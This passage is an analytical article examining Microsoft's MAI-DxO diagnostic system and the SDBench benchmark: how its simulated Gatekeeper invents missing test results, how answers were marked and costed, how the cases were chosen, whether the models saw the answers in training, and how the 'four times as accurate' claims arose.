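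The opening summary gave little more than the patient's age, her breathlessness and swelling, and where her soft tissue had thickened. The test-taker had to ask for anything else. Questions about history or examination findings could be in ordinary language, but test orders had to be specific, such as "CBC" (complete blood count) rather than "blood work."

MAI-DxO began with 15 questions, in three batches of five. The replies showed that her breathlessness had developed over two months, that she had been very thirsty and passing a lot of urine, and what her recent scans had found. The system then ranked IgG4-related disease, an immune condition that can thicken tissue in many organs, ahead of Erdheim-Chester disease and lymphoma. It ordered three cheap sets of blood tests. The IgG4 level was normal, so the system moved Erdheim-Chester disease to the top of its list and ordered the biopsy,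 leg X-rays and mutation test. All three results fitted that disease, and the system entered the correct diagnosis after 21 replies from the Gatekeeper.

A doctor following the same route would have needed 21 separate messages, because the doctors' interface took one request at a time. Nori and colleagues designed it that way for ease of use, while MAI-DxO could send up to five questions or three tests together. To see whether this mattered, they ran MAI-DxO both ways on the held-out cases. It solved 83.9% either way, and the average cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991 when it made one request at a time. The limit therefore didn't handicap MAI-DxO, but the experiment didn't test how it affects a person who has to type each request.

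After MAI-DxO entered a diagnosis, an automatic message asked whether it was sure and suggested considering other diseases or further tests. In this case it gave the same answer. The preprint describes no such message for the doctors and doesn't report how often the message changed the system's diagnosis. The message can't explain much of the gap between the system and the doctors, though, because o3 alone, with a short prompt and no such message, did almost as well as MAI-DxO.

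### Why the Gatekeeper makes up results

A published case runs to a few pages, and a test-taker can ask for details that aren't in it. In early trials with doctors and language models, a large share of requests were for missing information. The Gatekeeper originally replied "Not Available." But a test missing from the article probably hadn't mattered, so test-takers could take the reply as a hint that they were on the wrong track. The reply also discouraged sensible approaches that the hospital happened not to have taken.

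Nori and colleagues therefore changed the rule so that when the file has no answer, the Gatekeeper writes a realistic one that fits the rest of the case, and the test-taker isn't told it is invented. The benchmark's public page, which they put up with the 2026 version, describes the same rule.

The printed exchange labels each reply as real or synthetic, but test-takers never see the labels. Of the 21 replies about the woman with Erdheim-Chester disease, 12 were synthetic. These invented replies included the leg X-rays, the normal IgG4 blood level that moved the right disease to the top of the list, and the biopsy that then supported it. The mutation result came from the article.

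The Gatekeeper, which ran on OpenAI's o4-mini in the preprint, has access to the final diagnosis when it invents these test results, so an invented biopsy will tend to match the textbook description of the disease. Real biopsies can be ambiguous or miss the diseased tissue. If the invented results are too clear, SDBench is easier than real diagnosis for anyone who orders the right test, and both the doctors' and the AI's scores are somewhat too high. The AI may benefit more because it requests more information, but nobody has measured the effect.

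To check whether the Gatekeeper gives answers away, the researchers had a panel of physicians review 508 replies, both real and synthetic. The panel looked for hints at the diagnosis, results that nobody had ordered, interpretations of test results, and decisive findings revealed too early. It flagged eight replies as possible problems but, after discussing them, concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis.

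Finding no leaks in 508 replies makes frequent leaks unlikely but doesn't rule out rare ones. The result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6% per reply. The doctors received about 14 replies per case, so at that rate they would have seen a leak in roughly one case in 12. Any leaks would have helped the AI too, so they are a bigger concern for the absolute scores than for the comparison between the doctors and the AI.

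The reviewers mainly looked for leaks, and the preprint reports no separate test of how realistic the Gatekeeper's invented results are. One such test would be to delete a known result from a case file, have the Gatekeeper invent a replacement, and compare the two.

### How much time the doctors spent and what they asked

On average, the doctors in the preprint spent 11.8 minutes on a case, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests. That is one question or test every 51 seconds, including the time to read the last reply, think and type. The average doctor spent about seven hours on 36 cases.

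Microsoft set no limit on session length or the number of tests, so the doctors could have taken longer. But it asked them to complete as many cases as possible during the study period, which gave them a reason to work quickly. They didn't find out whether their diagnoses were right. The preprint doesn't mention payment, so it is unclear whether the doctors had a financial reason to hurry or to be careful.

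The doctors in the 2026 version also asked few questions, an average of 5.6 before ordering their first test, compared with 25.5 for the AI, according to one press report. These figures are less certain than the preprint's because they come from a single secondary source. But they are plausible, since the preprint's doctors asked 6.6 questions per case and MAI-DxO asked 15 before its first test in the printed exchange.

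Counting questions probably understates the difference between MAI-DxO and the doctors, because a long question counts the same as a short one like "Any fever?" MAI-DxO's questions were long, and one of them covered chest pain, cough, palpitations, fever, night sweats, weight change, abdominal discomfort and changes in urine or bowel habits.

A fuller history can determine whether a doctor reaches the right diagnosis. One clue in the scurvy case was that the patient ate little fruit, and a doctor who stops after five or six questions may never ask about diet.

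The doctors may have asked so little because they had to type every question to a computer, with dozens more cases waiting. In that case their score is too low, because people speak several times faster than they type and a doctor could cover much more in 12 minutes of conversation. But if they are just as brief with real patients, the habit is part of how they diagnose and belongs in their score. Distinguishing these explanations would require a group of doctors who spoke to a patient or an actor, and neither version of the study had one.

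### What the format may have cost the doctors

Doctors who spent more tended to be more accurate, which fits the idea that some doctors stopped too early but doesn't prove it. Better doctors may think of more diseases and therefore order more tests, in which case telling the others to order more would do little to improve their accuracy.

Fatigue and boredom may also have affected the doctors' performance. Seven hours of difficult cases without feedback is tedious, and no patient would suffer from a careless answer. Microsoft could check for this in its existing data. Each doctor saw the cases in random order, so the early and late cases should be about equally hard on average. If accuracy or time per case fell as the doctors went on, they were probably getting tired or losing interest. The preprint doesn't report whether either fell.

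The effects of typing and of having no patient in the room are both conjecture, though the absence of a patient could plausibly matter. A doctor who meets a patient may notice yellow skin, a limp or labored breathing without looking for it. In SDBench, the doctor learns about such signs only by asking. The AI has to ask too, but only the doctors can't use a skill they have practiced for years.

The text format also helped the doctors in some ways. The Gatekeeper's answers were in precise clinical language, with dates and doses, whereas real patients forget when a symptom began, leave things out or describe a problem misleadingly. Test results also came back within seconds, even for a biopsy, so the rest of the case was still fresh in the doctor's mind.

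The lack of images probably made less difference. The Gatekeeper describes scans in words, and generalists often rely on a radiologist's written report. A photograph would help more with a rash, which an experienced doctor may recognize at a glance but struggle to identify from a description. Nori and colleagues list images as a possible addition to later versions.

Together, these disadvantages could have lowered the doctors' scores substantially, but the effect would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. If the format had halved the doctors' accuracy, their true closed-book score in the preprint would be about 40%, half of what MAI-DxO scored with a spending limit.

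### How the Judge marked the answer

The Judge, which ran on o3 in the preprint, compared the test-taker's diagnosis with the published one, using the full case file and a marking guide written by physicians. The guide covered the disease itself, its cause, its location in the body, and how specific and complete the answer was.

| Score | Meaning | Counts as correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The same diagnosis as the published one, or a more specific version with only relevant additions | Yes |
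| 4 | The right disease, with a secondary detail missing or slightly wrong; treatment would stay largely the same | Yes |
| 3 | The right general category, with a major error in cause, location or type, or a correct diagnosis listed with an unrelated one | No |
| 2 | Only superficially similar, such as a symptom without its cause or a different disease from the same category | No |
| 1 | Completely wrong, and likely to lead to harmful care | No |

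The cut-off is at 4 because a patient with that diagnosis would still get largely the right treatment.

Suppose the published diagnosis is an infection of the heart valves caused by the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. A doctor who answers "bacterial endocarditis" has named the disease but not the species, and should get a 4, which counts as correct. Nori and colleagues use these two diagnoses as an example of different wording that leads to the same treatment. A doctor who answers "fungal endocarditis" has the right organ and the right general kind of illness but the wrong cause. The patient would get the wrong drugs, so the answer would probably get a 3 and be counted as wrong.

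A doctor can also drop to a 3 by hedging, because the guide allows at most a 3 for a correct diagnosis given with an unrelated one, such as "*Staphylococcus aureus* endocarditis or lupus." This could have lowered the doctors' scores if they misunderstood what to enter. The preprint mostly describes a single final diagnosis, but its description of the doctors' interface mentions a "differential diagnosis," which normally means a list of possibilities. This may just be loose wording, but if some doctors did enter lists, the Judge would have marked them down even when they included the right disease.

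The guide is even stricter with answers that don't give a cause. For the newborn whose low blood sugar came from a tumor, "neonatal hypoglycemia" is true and useful to notice, but it would probably get a 2 because it names the problem without explaining it.

Nori and colleagues chart the results case by case but don't state how many of the doctors' answers got a 3. That number would help in interpreting the 19.9%. A doctor who mostly gets 3s is often close to the right diagnosis and may need only one more test or a word with a colleague, while one who mostly gets 1s is far from it.

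#### Did the Judge mark fairly?

Physicians at Microsoft independently marked 112 of the answers. These were the 56 diagnoses that the most accurate version of MAI-DxO gave on the held-out cases, and one doctor's diagnosis chosen at random for each case. The researchers then compared these marks with the Judge's, counting only whether each answer was marked correct or incorrect.

The study reports the markers' agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for how often two markers would agree by chance. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus that chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.87 for the doctors' answers and 0.70 for the AI's.

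The Judge was not noticeably worse at marking the AI's answers, despite the lower kappa. With five disagreements in all and 56 answers in each set, the two kappas are possible only if three disagreements were about the AI's answers and two were about the doctors'. So the markers agreed on 53 of 56 answers from the AI (95%) and 54 of 56 from the doctors (96%).

The kappas differ because chance agreement is higher for the AI. About nine in ten of its answers were marked correct, and two markers passing answers at random at that rate would agree about 82% of the time. Kappa is then (0.946 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.70. Chance agreement was about 73% for the doctors' answers, so a similar number of disagreements gives a kappa of 0.87.

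In the preprint's main results, MAI-DxO ran on o3, the same model that marked the answers. The Judge might therefore have marked answers too generously when they were phrased the way o3 would phrase them. The physicians' check is evidence against this. They disagreed with the Judge on five of 112 answers, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict, so it was too generous at most once.

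The physicians who did the check worked for the company whose system they were marking, and the preprint doesn't mention whether they knew which answers came from the AI. Even so, using their marks would have changed the AI's score on those 56 cases by about five points at most and the doctors' by less than four, which hardly matters when the gap between them is about 60 points.

A bigger limitation is that the Judge marks only the final diagnosis. A lucky guess counts as much as careful reasoning, and a doctor who reasons well but makes one mistake at the end gets no credit. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, argue that tests of these agents should also assess clinical reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources. SDBench measures resource use by adding up costs. It has no separate measure of safety, so a risky biopsy counts against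 the test-taker only through its price.

### How much the work-ups cost

SDBench charges $300 per visit and adds a price for each test. A language model translates each test order into US medical billing codes, which SDBench looks up in a 2023 price list from a large US health system. This worked for more than 98% of the tests, and a language model estimated the price of the rest. Nori and colleagues call the resulting figures first-order approximations. The figures leave out costs such as patients' travel and the time doctors spend writing reports.

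A visit covers any number of questions in a row and ends when the test-taker orders a test. MAI-DxO's 15 questions about the woman with Erdheim-Chester disease therefore cost $300, and 25 would have cost the same. A doctor who asks three questions, orders a blood test, asks two more, orders a scan and then asks a final one pays $900 for the six questions. This pricing suits a system that asks everything at the start. It is less suited to hospital inpatients, because a doctor on a ward can return to the bedside and ask another question at little extra cost.

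The preprint doesn't report how many visits the doctors used. If they asked all their questions in one visit, $2,663 of their average cost of $2,963 went to tests, or about $370 per test.

The preprint's AI costs below cover all 304 cases, while the doctors' costs cover the 56 held-out cases. The 2026 figures come from Antipov's report.

| Version | Who took the test | Cost per case | Compared with doctors | Correct |
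|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Physicians, closed-book | $2,963 | – | 19.9% |
| Preprint | MAI-DxO, spending limit | $2,396 | 19% less | 79.9% |
| Preprint | MAI-DxO, no limit | $4,735 | 60% more | 81.9% |
| Preprint | MAI-DxO, ensemble | $7,184 | 142% more | 85.5% |
| *Science* | Physicians | $4,725 | – | 22.3% or 36.1%, depending on the arm |
| *Science* | MAI-DxO, tighter budget | $1,303 | 72% less | 79.6% |
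| *Science* | MAI-DxO, looser budget | $2,241 | 53% less | 80.9% |
| *Science* | MAI-DxO, no limit | $5,431 | 15% more | 83.2% |

The 20% saving over physicians reported in the preprint's abstract applies to the version of MAI-DxO with a spending limit. Without a limit, MAI-DxO cost more than the doctors. The most accurate version cost more than twice as much as the doctors because several panels worked on each case and SDBench charged for all the different tests the panels ordered.

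In the preprint, MAI-DxO's costs averaged $3,991 on the held-out cases when it made one request at a time, as the doctors did. That was about 35% more than the doctors' average. The researchers don't specify the budget setting for this run, but the same configuration's cost in the usual batched mode was close to the no-limit figure in the table.

International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) says the system had higher accuracy and lower estimated testing costs. On the NEJM cases, only the versions with a budget had both.

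Reports also differ on whether Microsoft compared the system's cost with that of other systems or of doctors. EconoTimes reports that the cost-optimized version reached 81% accuracy at less than half the cost of "comparison systems," and 박 also describes the saving as relative to existing systems. 凤凰网 describes it as relative to doctors. Antipov's figures fit the claim about doctors, since $2,241 is 47% of $4,725. The claim about other systems may also be true, as it was in the preprint when the comparison was with o3 alone.

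#### Is a cheap wrong diagnosis cheap?

The doctors' costs look low partly because SDBench stops counting costs when the test-taker gives a diagnosis. A doctor who gives up after two blood tests and guesses wrong therefore has a very low recorded cost. In a hospital, that patient would stay ill, and someone would order more tests or start the wrong treatment. Nori and colleagues make a similar point about the weaker language models, which saved money by never considering the diseases they should have tested for.

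Dividing the cost per case by the share of correct diagnoses partly corrects for this. In the preprint, the cost per correct diagnosis was about $14,900 for the doctors, $3,000 for MAI-DxO with a spending limit, and $8,400 for MAI-DxO as an ensemble, its most expensive version. The doctors' figure is higher mostly because they were less accurate, so anything that made their accuracy score too low also made this figure too high.

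Cost may also have influenced the doctors' choices less than MAI-DxO's. With a spending limit, MAI-DxO received a test's estimated price before placing the order and could cancel it. The preprint mentions no budget for the doctors and no price estimates in their interface. If they had neither, the study compared a system set up to save money with doctors who had little reason to. Doctors who could see the prices might have spent less, though they might also have skipped a test they needed.

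All these costs depend on one health system's prices. A hospital with cheap scans and expensive laboratory work would get different totals, which could reverse the order of the doctors and the no-limit version of MAI-DxO, whose totals were only 15% apart in 2026. 박 reports that Microsoft is making its cost-estimation method available to researchers, so an outside group could repeat the calculation with another hospital's price list.

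## The cases: published puzzles and emergency admissions

Microsoft's two sets of cases, the NEJM conference cases and the emergency admissions, are very different. Doctors did much better on the emergency cases than on the NEJM cases, while the AI did slightly worse on the emergency cases.

### How a patient becomes an NEJM conference case

Nori and colleagues note on the benchmark's public page that the journal publishes the cases as *Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital*. Doctors read the series to learn how to reason through confusing cases, so the journal has little reason to publish obvious ones. This is why the doctors' low scores did not surprise Nori and colleagues.

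Microsoft took 304 published cases in a row, so it could not pick harder ones or ones that suited its system. The journal's case of June 26, 2025 was its 18th of that year, or about three a month. At that rate, 304 cases cover a little over eight years, which fits the stated span of 2017 to 2025.

The journal itself is very selective, though, publishing three cases a month, or fewer than 40 a year. By comparison, *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) reports about 425,000 stays between 2011 and 2019 in the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, another Boston hospital, or about 47,000 a year.

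The journal also chooses cases with a known diagnosis, so it leaves out patients whose illness nobody could explain. Doctors eventually diagnosed nearly every patient in the set, usually with the help of specialists and sometimes only after an operation.

The doctors' 20% accuracy is a poor estimate of how often a generalist is right on an ordinary day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 100 of a family doctor's patients has a case as puzzling as the conference cases, and that the doctor diagnoses 95% of the others correctly. Overall accuracy is 94.3% if the doctor solves 20% of the puzzling cases and 94.9% if the doctor solves 80%. With any similar mix, a fourfold difference on the hardest cases barely changes overall accuracy. It could still matter a great deal to those few patients, because many of the illnesses in the series are serious.

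### No healthy patients

Nobody in the NEJM set is healthy or has a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and say they therefore could not measure how often MAI-DxO diagnoses a disease the patient doesn't have, and that they don't know whether its advantage extends to everyday conditions.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can hide. A pheochromocytoma is a rare tumor, usually of the adrenal gland, that can cause headaches, sweating and a racing heart, as can panic attacks. Of 1,000 clinic patients with these symptoms, 10 have the tumor and 990 have something harmless. An eager doctor diagnoses the tumor in 90% of the patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. A cautious doctor diagnoses it in 30% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't.

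| Result | Eager doctor | Cautious doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test where every patient has the tumor | 90% | 30% |
| Tumors found among the 10 clinic patients who have one | 9 | 3 |
| False alarms among the 990 who don't | 99 | 10 |
| Correct diagnoses among all 1,000 clinic patients | 90% | 98% |

The eager doctor easily outscores the cautious one on a test made up of rare diseases but makes almost six times as many mistakes in the clinic. The cautious doctor isn't necessarily better, though. The eager doctor finds six more tumors but raises 89 more false alarms, about 15 for each extra tumor, and some patients would accept that trade. But a test without healthy patients includes none of those extra false alarms, so it measures only the benefit of the eager doctor's approach.

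Nobody knows whether MAI-DxO resembles the eager doctor. Favoring rare diseases can help only so much, because the Judge requires the right diagnosis and the set includes some common illnesses, such as Covid-19 pneumonia. It would mainly help a test-taker who can name a great many rare diseases, as a large language model can and most family doctors cannot.

The set probably also penalizes habits that serve generalists well at work. A family doctor learns to consider common explanations first, because they are usually correct. The preprint doesn't mention whether the doctors knew where the cases came from. Any who didn't know may have needed several cases to realize that the usual odds didn't apply. MAI-DxO's developers refined its instructions on cases from the same series, so they could have fitted the system to patients who are all seriously ill.

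The same problem affects test orders, because every SDBench case has something for a test to find. Scans of healthy people often show harmless abnormalities, which lead to more scans and sometimes to a biopsy. A system that orders many tests would find them more often than a doctor who orders few, but the NEJM cases can't show how often.

Microsoft could measure false alarms with the tools it already has. It could add 100 patients whose breathlessness comes from anxiety or lack of exercise, let the Gatekeeper supply normal results, and count how often doctors and AI systems diagnose a serious disease. Nori and colleagues call for new case collections in which diseases are as common as in real life.

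### 304 cases for the AI, 56 for the doctors

For the preprint, Microsoft's developers used the 248 older NEJM cases while building MAI-DxO. They did not run any version of the system on the 56 held-out cases, which date from 2024 and 2025, until they had settled its design.

This guards against overfitting, where a system does well on the cases its makers worked with and worse on new ones. MAI-DxO's developers wrote and revised the underlying model's instructions, though they didn't retrain the model. Someone who notices that the system keeps missing a certain kind of infection can add a line to the instructions that fixes those cases without improving the system in general.

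The doctors attempted only the held-out cases, while the headline comparison uses MAI-DxO's score on all 304. In the preprint, this mismatch didn't favor the AI, which tended to do slightly better on the held-out cases than on the full set. MAI-DxO scored 83.9% on the held-out cases and 81.9% on the full set. If both scores come from the same setting, as their similar costs suggest, its lead over the doctors was 64 percentage points on the held-out cases and 62 in the headline comparison.

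The two-point difference shows that a comparison on identical cases would have changed the preprint's result little. It is no evidence that the newer cases are easier, because with only 56 cases, a score of 83.9% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 72% to 91%.

The same check is not possible for the 2026 version because the press reports and the benchmark's public page give no separate AI score for the cases the doctors attempted. On that page, Nori and colleagues say that published results combine the "validation" and "test" sets. In the preprint, those terms refer to the 248 and 56 cases respectively, so the 83.2% very probably still includes the cases used in development.

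If Microsoft kept the same 56 cases for 2026, its developers could also have studied the system's earlier failures before changing it, because the preprint charts how MAI-DxO and the doctors did on each case. Tuning the virtual panel to familiar cases could have inflated only the 4.3 points that the panel added to GPT-5's own score, so this can't explain much of the result.

The mismatch in case numbers is also unlikely to matter much. In 95% of random samples of 56 cases from the 304, MAI-DxO's score would fall within about nine points of 83.2%, which is far less than its 47-point lead over the open-book doctors. However, the held-out cases are the newest rather than a random sample, so they are the least likely to be in a model's training data.

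### Could the models have read the answers?

A model trained on one of the journal's articles might recognize the patient from an unusual combination of findings and recall the diagnosis without working it out. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have trained on the articles despite the paywall.

Their main defense is the date of the held-out cases, since a model can't have read an article that appeared after its training data ended. In one of the preprint's chart captions, they describe the held-out cases as "provably outside the training corpora," but in the main text they claim this only for the majority of them. The weaker claim is safer because the cases go back to 2024 and the study included many models with different cut-off dates.

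The defense is also weaker for newer models. At about three cases a month, the 56 held-out cases run from roughly January 2024 to June 2025. Training data that ends in mid-2024 could include about a third of them, data that ends in December 2024 about two thirds, and data that ends after June 2025 all of them. A model's training data must end before about October 2024 for most of the cases to be safely new to it.

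Microsoft tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 for the 2026 version. Both are newer than any model in the preprint, so the preprint's argument doesn't automatically apply to them. Applying it would require comparing each model's training cut-off date with the dates of the cases, which the press reports don't do. In both versions, the 248 older cases could have been in the models' training data, and they make up more than four fifths of the set behind the headline score.

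There is some evidence that recall wasn't doing most of the work in the preprint:

- The AI did no worse on the newest cases than on the older ones. If it had been remembering answers, its score should have dropped on cases it was less likely to have read. This evidence is fairly weak, because with 56 new cases, recall could have added up to about eight points on the older ones without showing in the results.
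- More accurate models tended to order more tests. A model that recognized the patient from the opening lines would have had little need for them.
- Microsoft ran MAI-DxO on the case of the woman with Erdheim-Chester disease on June 26, 2025, the day the journal published it. The underlying model can't have trained on that article, and the system still reached the right diagnosis. This is only one case, and Microsoft chose to print it.

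One version of MAI-DxO could provide a sharper test for memorization, because it makes a diagnosis from a case's two or three opening sentences alone. Those sentences rarely contain enough information to identify a rare disease, so a model that often succeeded on old cases but seldom on new ones would probably have memorized the old ones. The preprint's text doesn't discuss that comparison.

Newer cases would provide the cleanest test, because cases published after a model's release can't have been in its original training data. If the journal kept publishing about three a month, some 50 more appeared between the preprint and the *Science* article, nearly as many as the doctors attempted in 2025.

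The doctors could have seen some answers too, since many physicians read the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The preprint doesn't describe asking them whether they recognized a case, but given their low scores, they can't have recognized many. Remembering a striking case from last year's journal is also a fairly normal way for a doctor to use medical knowledge, whereas a model could in principle have stored hundreds of the articles.

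### The emergency admissions

The 325 emergency cases partly provide the everyday mix of diseases that Nori and colleagues wanted. The doctors diagnosed 46.8% of these cases correctly, and MAI-DxO diagnosed 80.3% correctly.

The cases come from the Beth Israel Deaconess database that Johnson and colleagues maintain. It includes vital signs, the nurses' first assessment on arrival, and patients' medications. EconoTimes describes the patients as more typical than the NEJM ones, and 凤凰网 describes the cases as common emergency presentations.

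The emergency patients may not be typical of everyone who comes to an emergency department. On the benchmark's page, Nori and colleagues describe the case files as similar in form to discharge summaries, which hospital doctors write when a patient leaves the ward. 박 also refers to the data as emergency admissions. People with a sprained ankle or a harmless chest pain usually go home without being admitted. If Microsoft used only admitted patients, it left out many of those with nothing seriously wrong, and false alarms would be hard to measure in these cases too.

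Microsoft used roughly one in 1,300 stays in the database, so the result depends heavily on how it chose those stays. A random sample of admissions would contain many straightforward cases, such as pneumonia in an elderly patient with a cough. A sample restricted to patients with a clear final diagnosis, or to those who needed several tests, would be quite different. The press reports don't describe how Microsoft made the selection.

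The emergency records may also contain less of the information the simulation needs than the NEJM articles do. An NEJM author includes the findings that matter so that readers can follow the reasoning, while a hospital doctor writes a discharge summary for whoever treats the patient next and may leave out much of what a test-taker would ask about. If the Gatekeeper follows the same rule as for the NEJM cases, it then has to generate more answers that are not in the record. The emergency records end in 2019, so no patient has Covid-19. Both sets of cases come mainly from large teaching hospitals in Boston, so neither represents rural clinics well.

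#### What counted as the right answer

The diagnosis in an NEJM case has been discussed in print by experts and usually has strong evidence behind it, whereas a hospital record contains whatever the treating doctors concluded. The press reports and the benchmark's main page don't explain how Microsoft turned these records into one correct answer per patient. The main page links to a description of the dataset on PhysioNet, the archive that distributes the hospital records, and that description would be the natural place for an explanation.

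How Microsoft determined the correct diagnosis matters because each method has a weakness. It could have taken the main diagnosis from the discharge summary, but the treating doctors may have been wrong, and an AI that corrected them would be marked wrong. It could have used billing codes, which hospitals assign partly to get paid. It could also have asked a panel of physicians to review each record, which is more reliable but limited to the information in the file.

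Ordinary patients also tend to have several problems at once. An 80-year-old might arrive confused, with pneumonia, a failing heart and kidney damage. A test-taker who answers "pneumonia" could be marked right or wrong, depending on which condition Microsoft treated as the main one.

Errors in the answer key would lower everyone's score and make the gap between the AI and the doctors look smaller. If one answer in 10 were wrong or impossible to guess, nobody could score above 90%. On the remaining cases, the doctors' 46.8% would be 52% and the AI's 80.3% would be 89%, so the gap would be 37 points instead of 33.5. But if the errors were ones other doctors would also make, the doctors in the test would get credit for repeating them, and the AI's true lead would be even larger.

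#### Why the gap was smaller

MAI-DxO led the doctors by 33.5 points on the emergency cases. On the NEJM cases, it led the open-book doctors by 47.1 points and the closed-book doctors by 60.9. Its lead was therefore about 29% smaller on the emergency cases if the doctors had references for them, and about 45% smaller if they didn't.

Nearly all of that change came from the doctors. They scored 10.7 points higher than the open-book doctors had on the NEJM cases, and 24.5 points higher than the closed-book doctors had. The AI scored 2.9 points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

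The most likely explanation for the doctors' improvement is that they know common diseases better than rare ones. If so, part of the AI's lead on the NEJM cases comes from the rarity of the diseases, and the lead might shrink further in a family doctor's office, where illnesses are even more common. But that extrapolates a long way from two sets of cases. If emergency physicians worked on this set, that could also have raised the score, even if the cases were no easier.

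It is stranger that the AI didn't also improve. Cases that are easier for doctors should be easier for GPT-5, which also has good knowledge of common diseases. Errors in the recorded diagnoses or thinner case files could have lowered its score. The model may also have memorized some NEJM articles, which would have raised its score on those cases but not on hospital records that researchers can use only under a data agreement. Or the system may have looked for rare diseases in patients with common ones, as the eager doctor does. The published scores don't separate these explanations, but a list of the AI's wrong answers on the emergency cases would. If the AI often diagnosed rare diseases in patients with common ones such as pneumonia, that would be the first direct evidence of a false-alarm problem.

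The doctors' score of 46.8% is also surprisingly low. If the cases are common emergencies, it would be alarming for doctors to get more than half of them wrong at work. It seems more likely that the test understates what doctors can do, because they had to type questions instead of examining a patient, or that the cases were harder than press descriptions suggest.

Another study of emergency patients found a much smaller difference. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%. The Public's Radio's *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors* describes what appears to be the same study, which used real patients from Beth Israel's emergency department. The researchers gave the model each patient's history instead of making it ask questions. If the physicians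 got the same notes, their scores couldn't suffer from asking too few questions, which may be one reason they trailed by only 12 percentage points. The emergency study and Microsoft's also used different models and marking rules, so comparing them can't show how much of Microsoft's 33.5-point gap comes from the question-and-answer format. Microsoft could find out by giving a new group of doctors the complete files for the same 325 patients.

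## How 22 and 36 percent become "up to four times"

Some reports of the *Science* article describe MAI-DxO as up to four times as accurate as doctors, and others as more than twice as accurate. The larger figure comes from the closed-book arm, where doctors scored 22.3%, and the smaller one from the open-book arm, where they scored 36.1%.

### The claim in 2025

Microsoft first used "four times" in June 2025, when the study had only a closed-book arm. King and Nori open their blog post by stating that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of the cases, a rate "more than four times higher" than that of experienced physicians. This figure is for the ensemble, the most accurate version of the system, which scored 85.5% to the physicians' 19.9%, a ratio of 4.3. The preprint's abstract makes nearly the same claim about the version with a spending limit, which scored 79.9%, a ratio of 4.0.

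Microsoft used "four times higher" loosely to mean "four times as high." Taken literally, the phrase would mean the doctors' 19.9% plus four times 19.9%, or 99.5%.

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, also made the claim, telling the Financial Times that the system was faster, cheaper and four times more accurate, according to OODA Loop's *Microsoft unveils AI diagnosis tool in effort to transform medicine*. The version with a spending limit fits that description on price and accuracy, since its diagnoses cost less than the doctors' and it scored 79.9%.

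As the claim spread, reports often left out conditions of the test. Fortune (2025) wrote that the tool diagnosed cases four times as accurately as physicians when both could ask questions, order tests and settle on a diagnosis. That description is accurate, but it omits that the doctors could not use textbooks or search engines.

Kantrowitz (2025) was more careful in *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman*. He introduced the interview with the doctors' 20% average and added in the same sentence that they could not search the web or speak with colleagues. He also wrote that they worked on the same cases as the AI, although they attempted only 56 of the 304. CMSWire ran the interview with a summary at the top that described the result as a fourfold improvement over human doctors and left out the restrictions on the doctors.

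Windows Central reported that David Sontag, a scientist at MIT, found the system exciting but urged caution about the findings because the doctors had no additional tools. The same coverage already used the phrase "up to four times." The "up to" was unnecessary then, because the three main settings of MAI-DxO with o3 gave multiples of 4.0, 4.1 and 4.3. In 2026 it covers a much wider range of multiples.

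### The claim in 2026

The *Science* version added a second physician score on the NEJM cases and another on the emergency cases, so Microsoft could now cite several multiples. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), from the news site Ummid, attributes the largest, "up to four times", to Microsoft. *Nowa AI Microsoftu zmiażdżyła lekarzy w testach. Wyniki przerażają* (2026), from the Polish site Spider's Web, cites the study's results for an up to fourfold advantage over primary care doctors. Neither report attributes the phrase to a named person.

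The researchers' summary is more restrained. In the passage that Ummid quotes, they compare the system's 83.2% and 80.3% with the generalists' 36.1% and 46.8%, without using a multiple. They also note that the results come from a controlled benchmark. On the NEJM cases, then, the researchers' main comparison changed between the two versions from doctors without references to doctors with them, and "four times" comes from the older comparison.

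Suleyman's remarks to The Verge, quoted in *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is Better at Diagnosing Patients Than Real Doctors* (Landymore, 2026), are mostly about the future. He expects "extremely impressive deployments" of such systems in 2027 and thinks they will change how doctors and hospitals deliver care.

Spider's Web also reports that Suleyman thinks AI could match doctors within a few years. That forecast makes sense if "four times" describes one test and matching doctors means doing most of their job. It would be odd if he believed AI was already four times as good as doctors in general.

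### The arithmetic

The table compares the same scores in three ways. The accuracy ratio is the AI's score divided by the doctors' score. The error ratio is the doctors' share of wrong answers divided by the AI's.

| Comparison | Doctors | MAI-DxO | Accuracy ratio | Difference in points | Error ratio | Accuracy ratio if the AI were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, closed-book | 19.9% | 79.9% | 4.0 | 60.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
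| *Science*, closed-book | 22.3% | 83.2% | 3.7 | 60.9 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| *Science*, open-book | 36.1% | 83.2% | 2.3 | 47.1 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| *Science*, emergency cases | 46.8% | 80.3% | 1.7 | 33.5 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

"Four times" can refer only to the closed-book doctors, who had no references. A system can't be four times as accurate as doctors who are right more than 25% of the time, and of the three physician averages in the *Science* version, only the closed-book one is below 25%. A system that solved every NEJM case would be only 2.8 times as accurate as the open-book doctors.

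Even against those doctors, the system with GPT-5 was 3.7 times as accurate. It would have needed to score 89.2% to be four times as accurate. According to Сизов, the version that ran on GPT-5.5 scored almost 87%, which is 3.9 times the doctors' accuracy. Rounding either figure up to four affects the comparison much less than the choice of doctors does.

### Why the multiple depends on the cases

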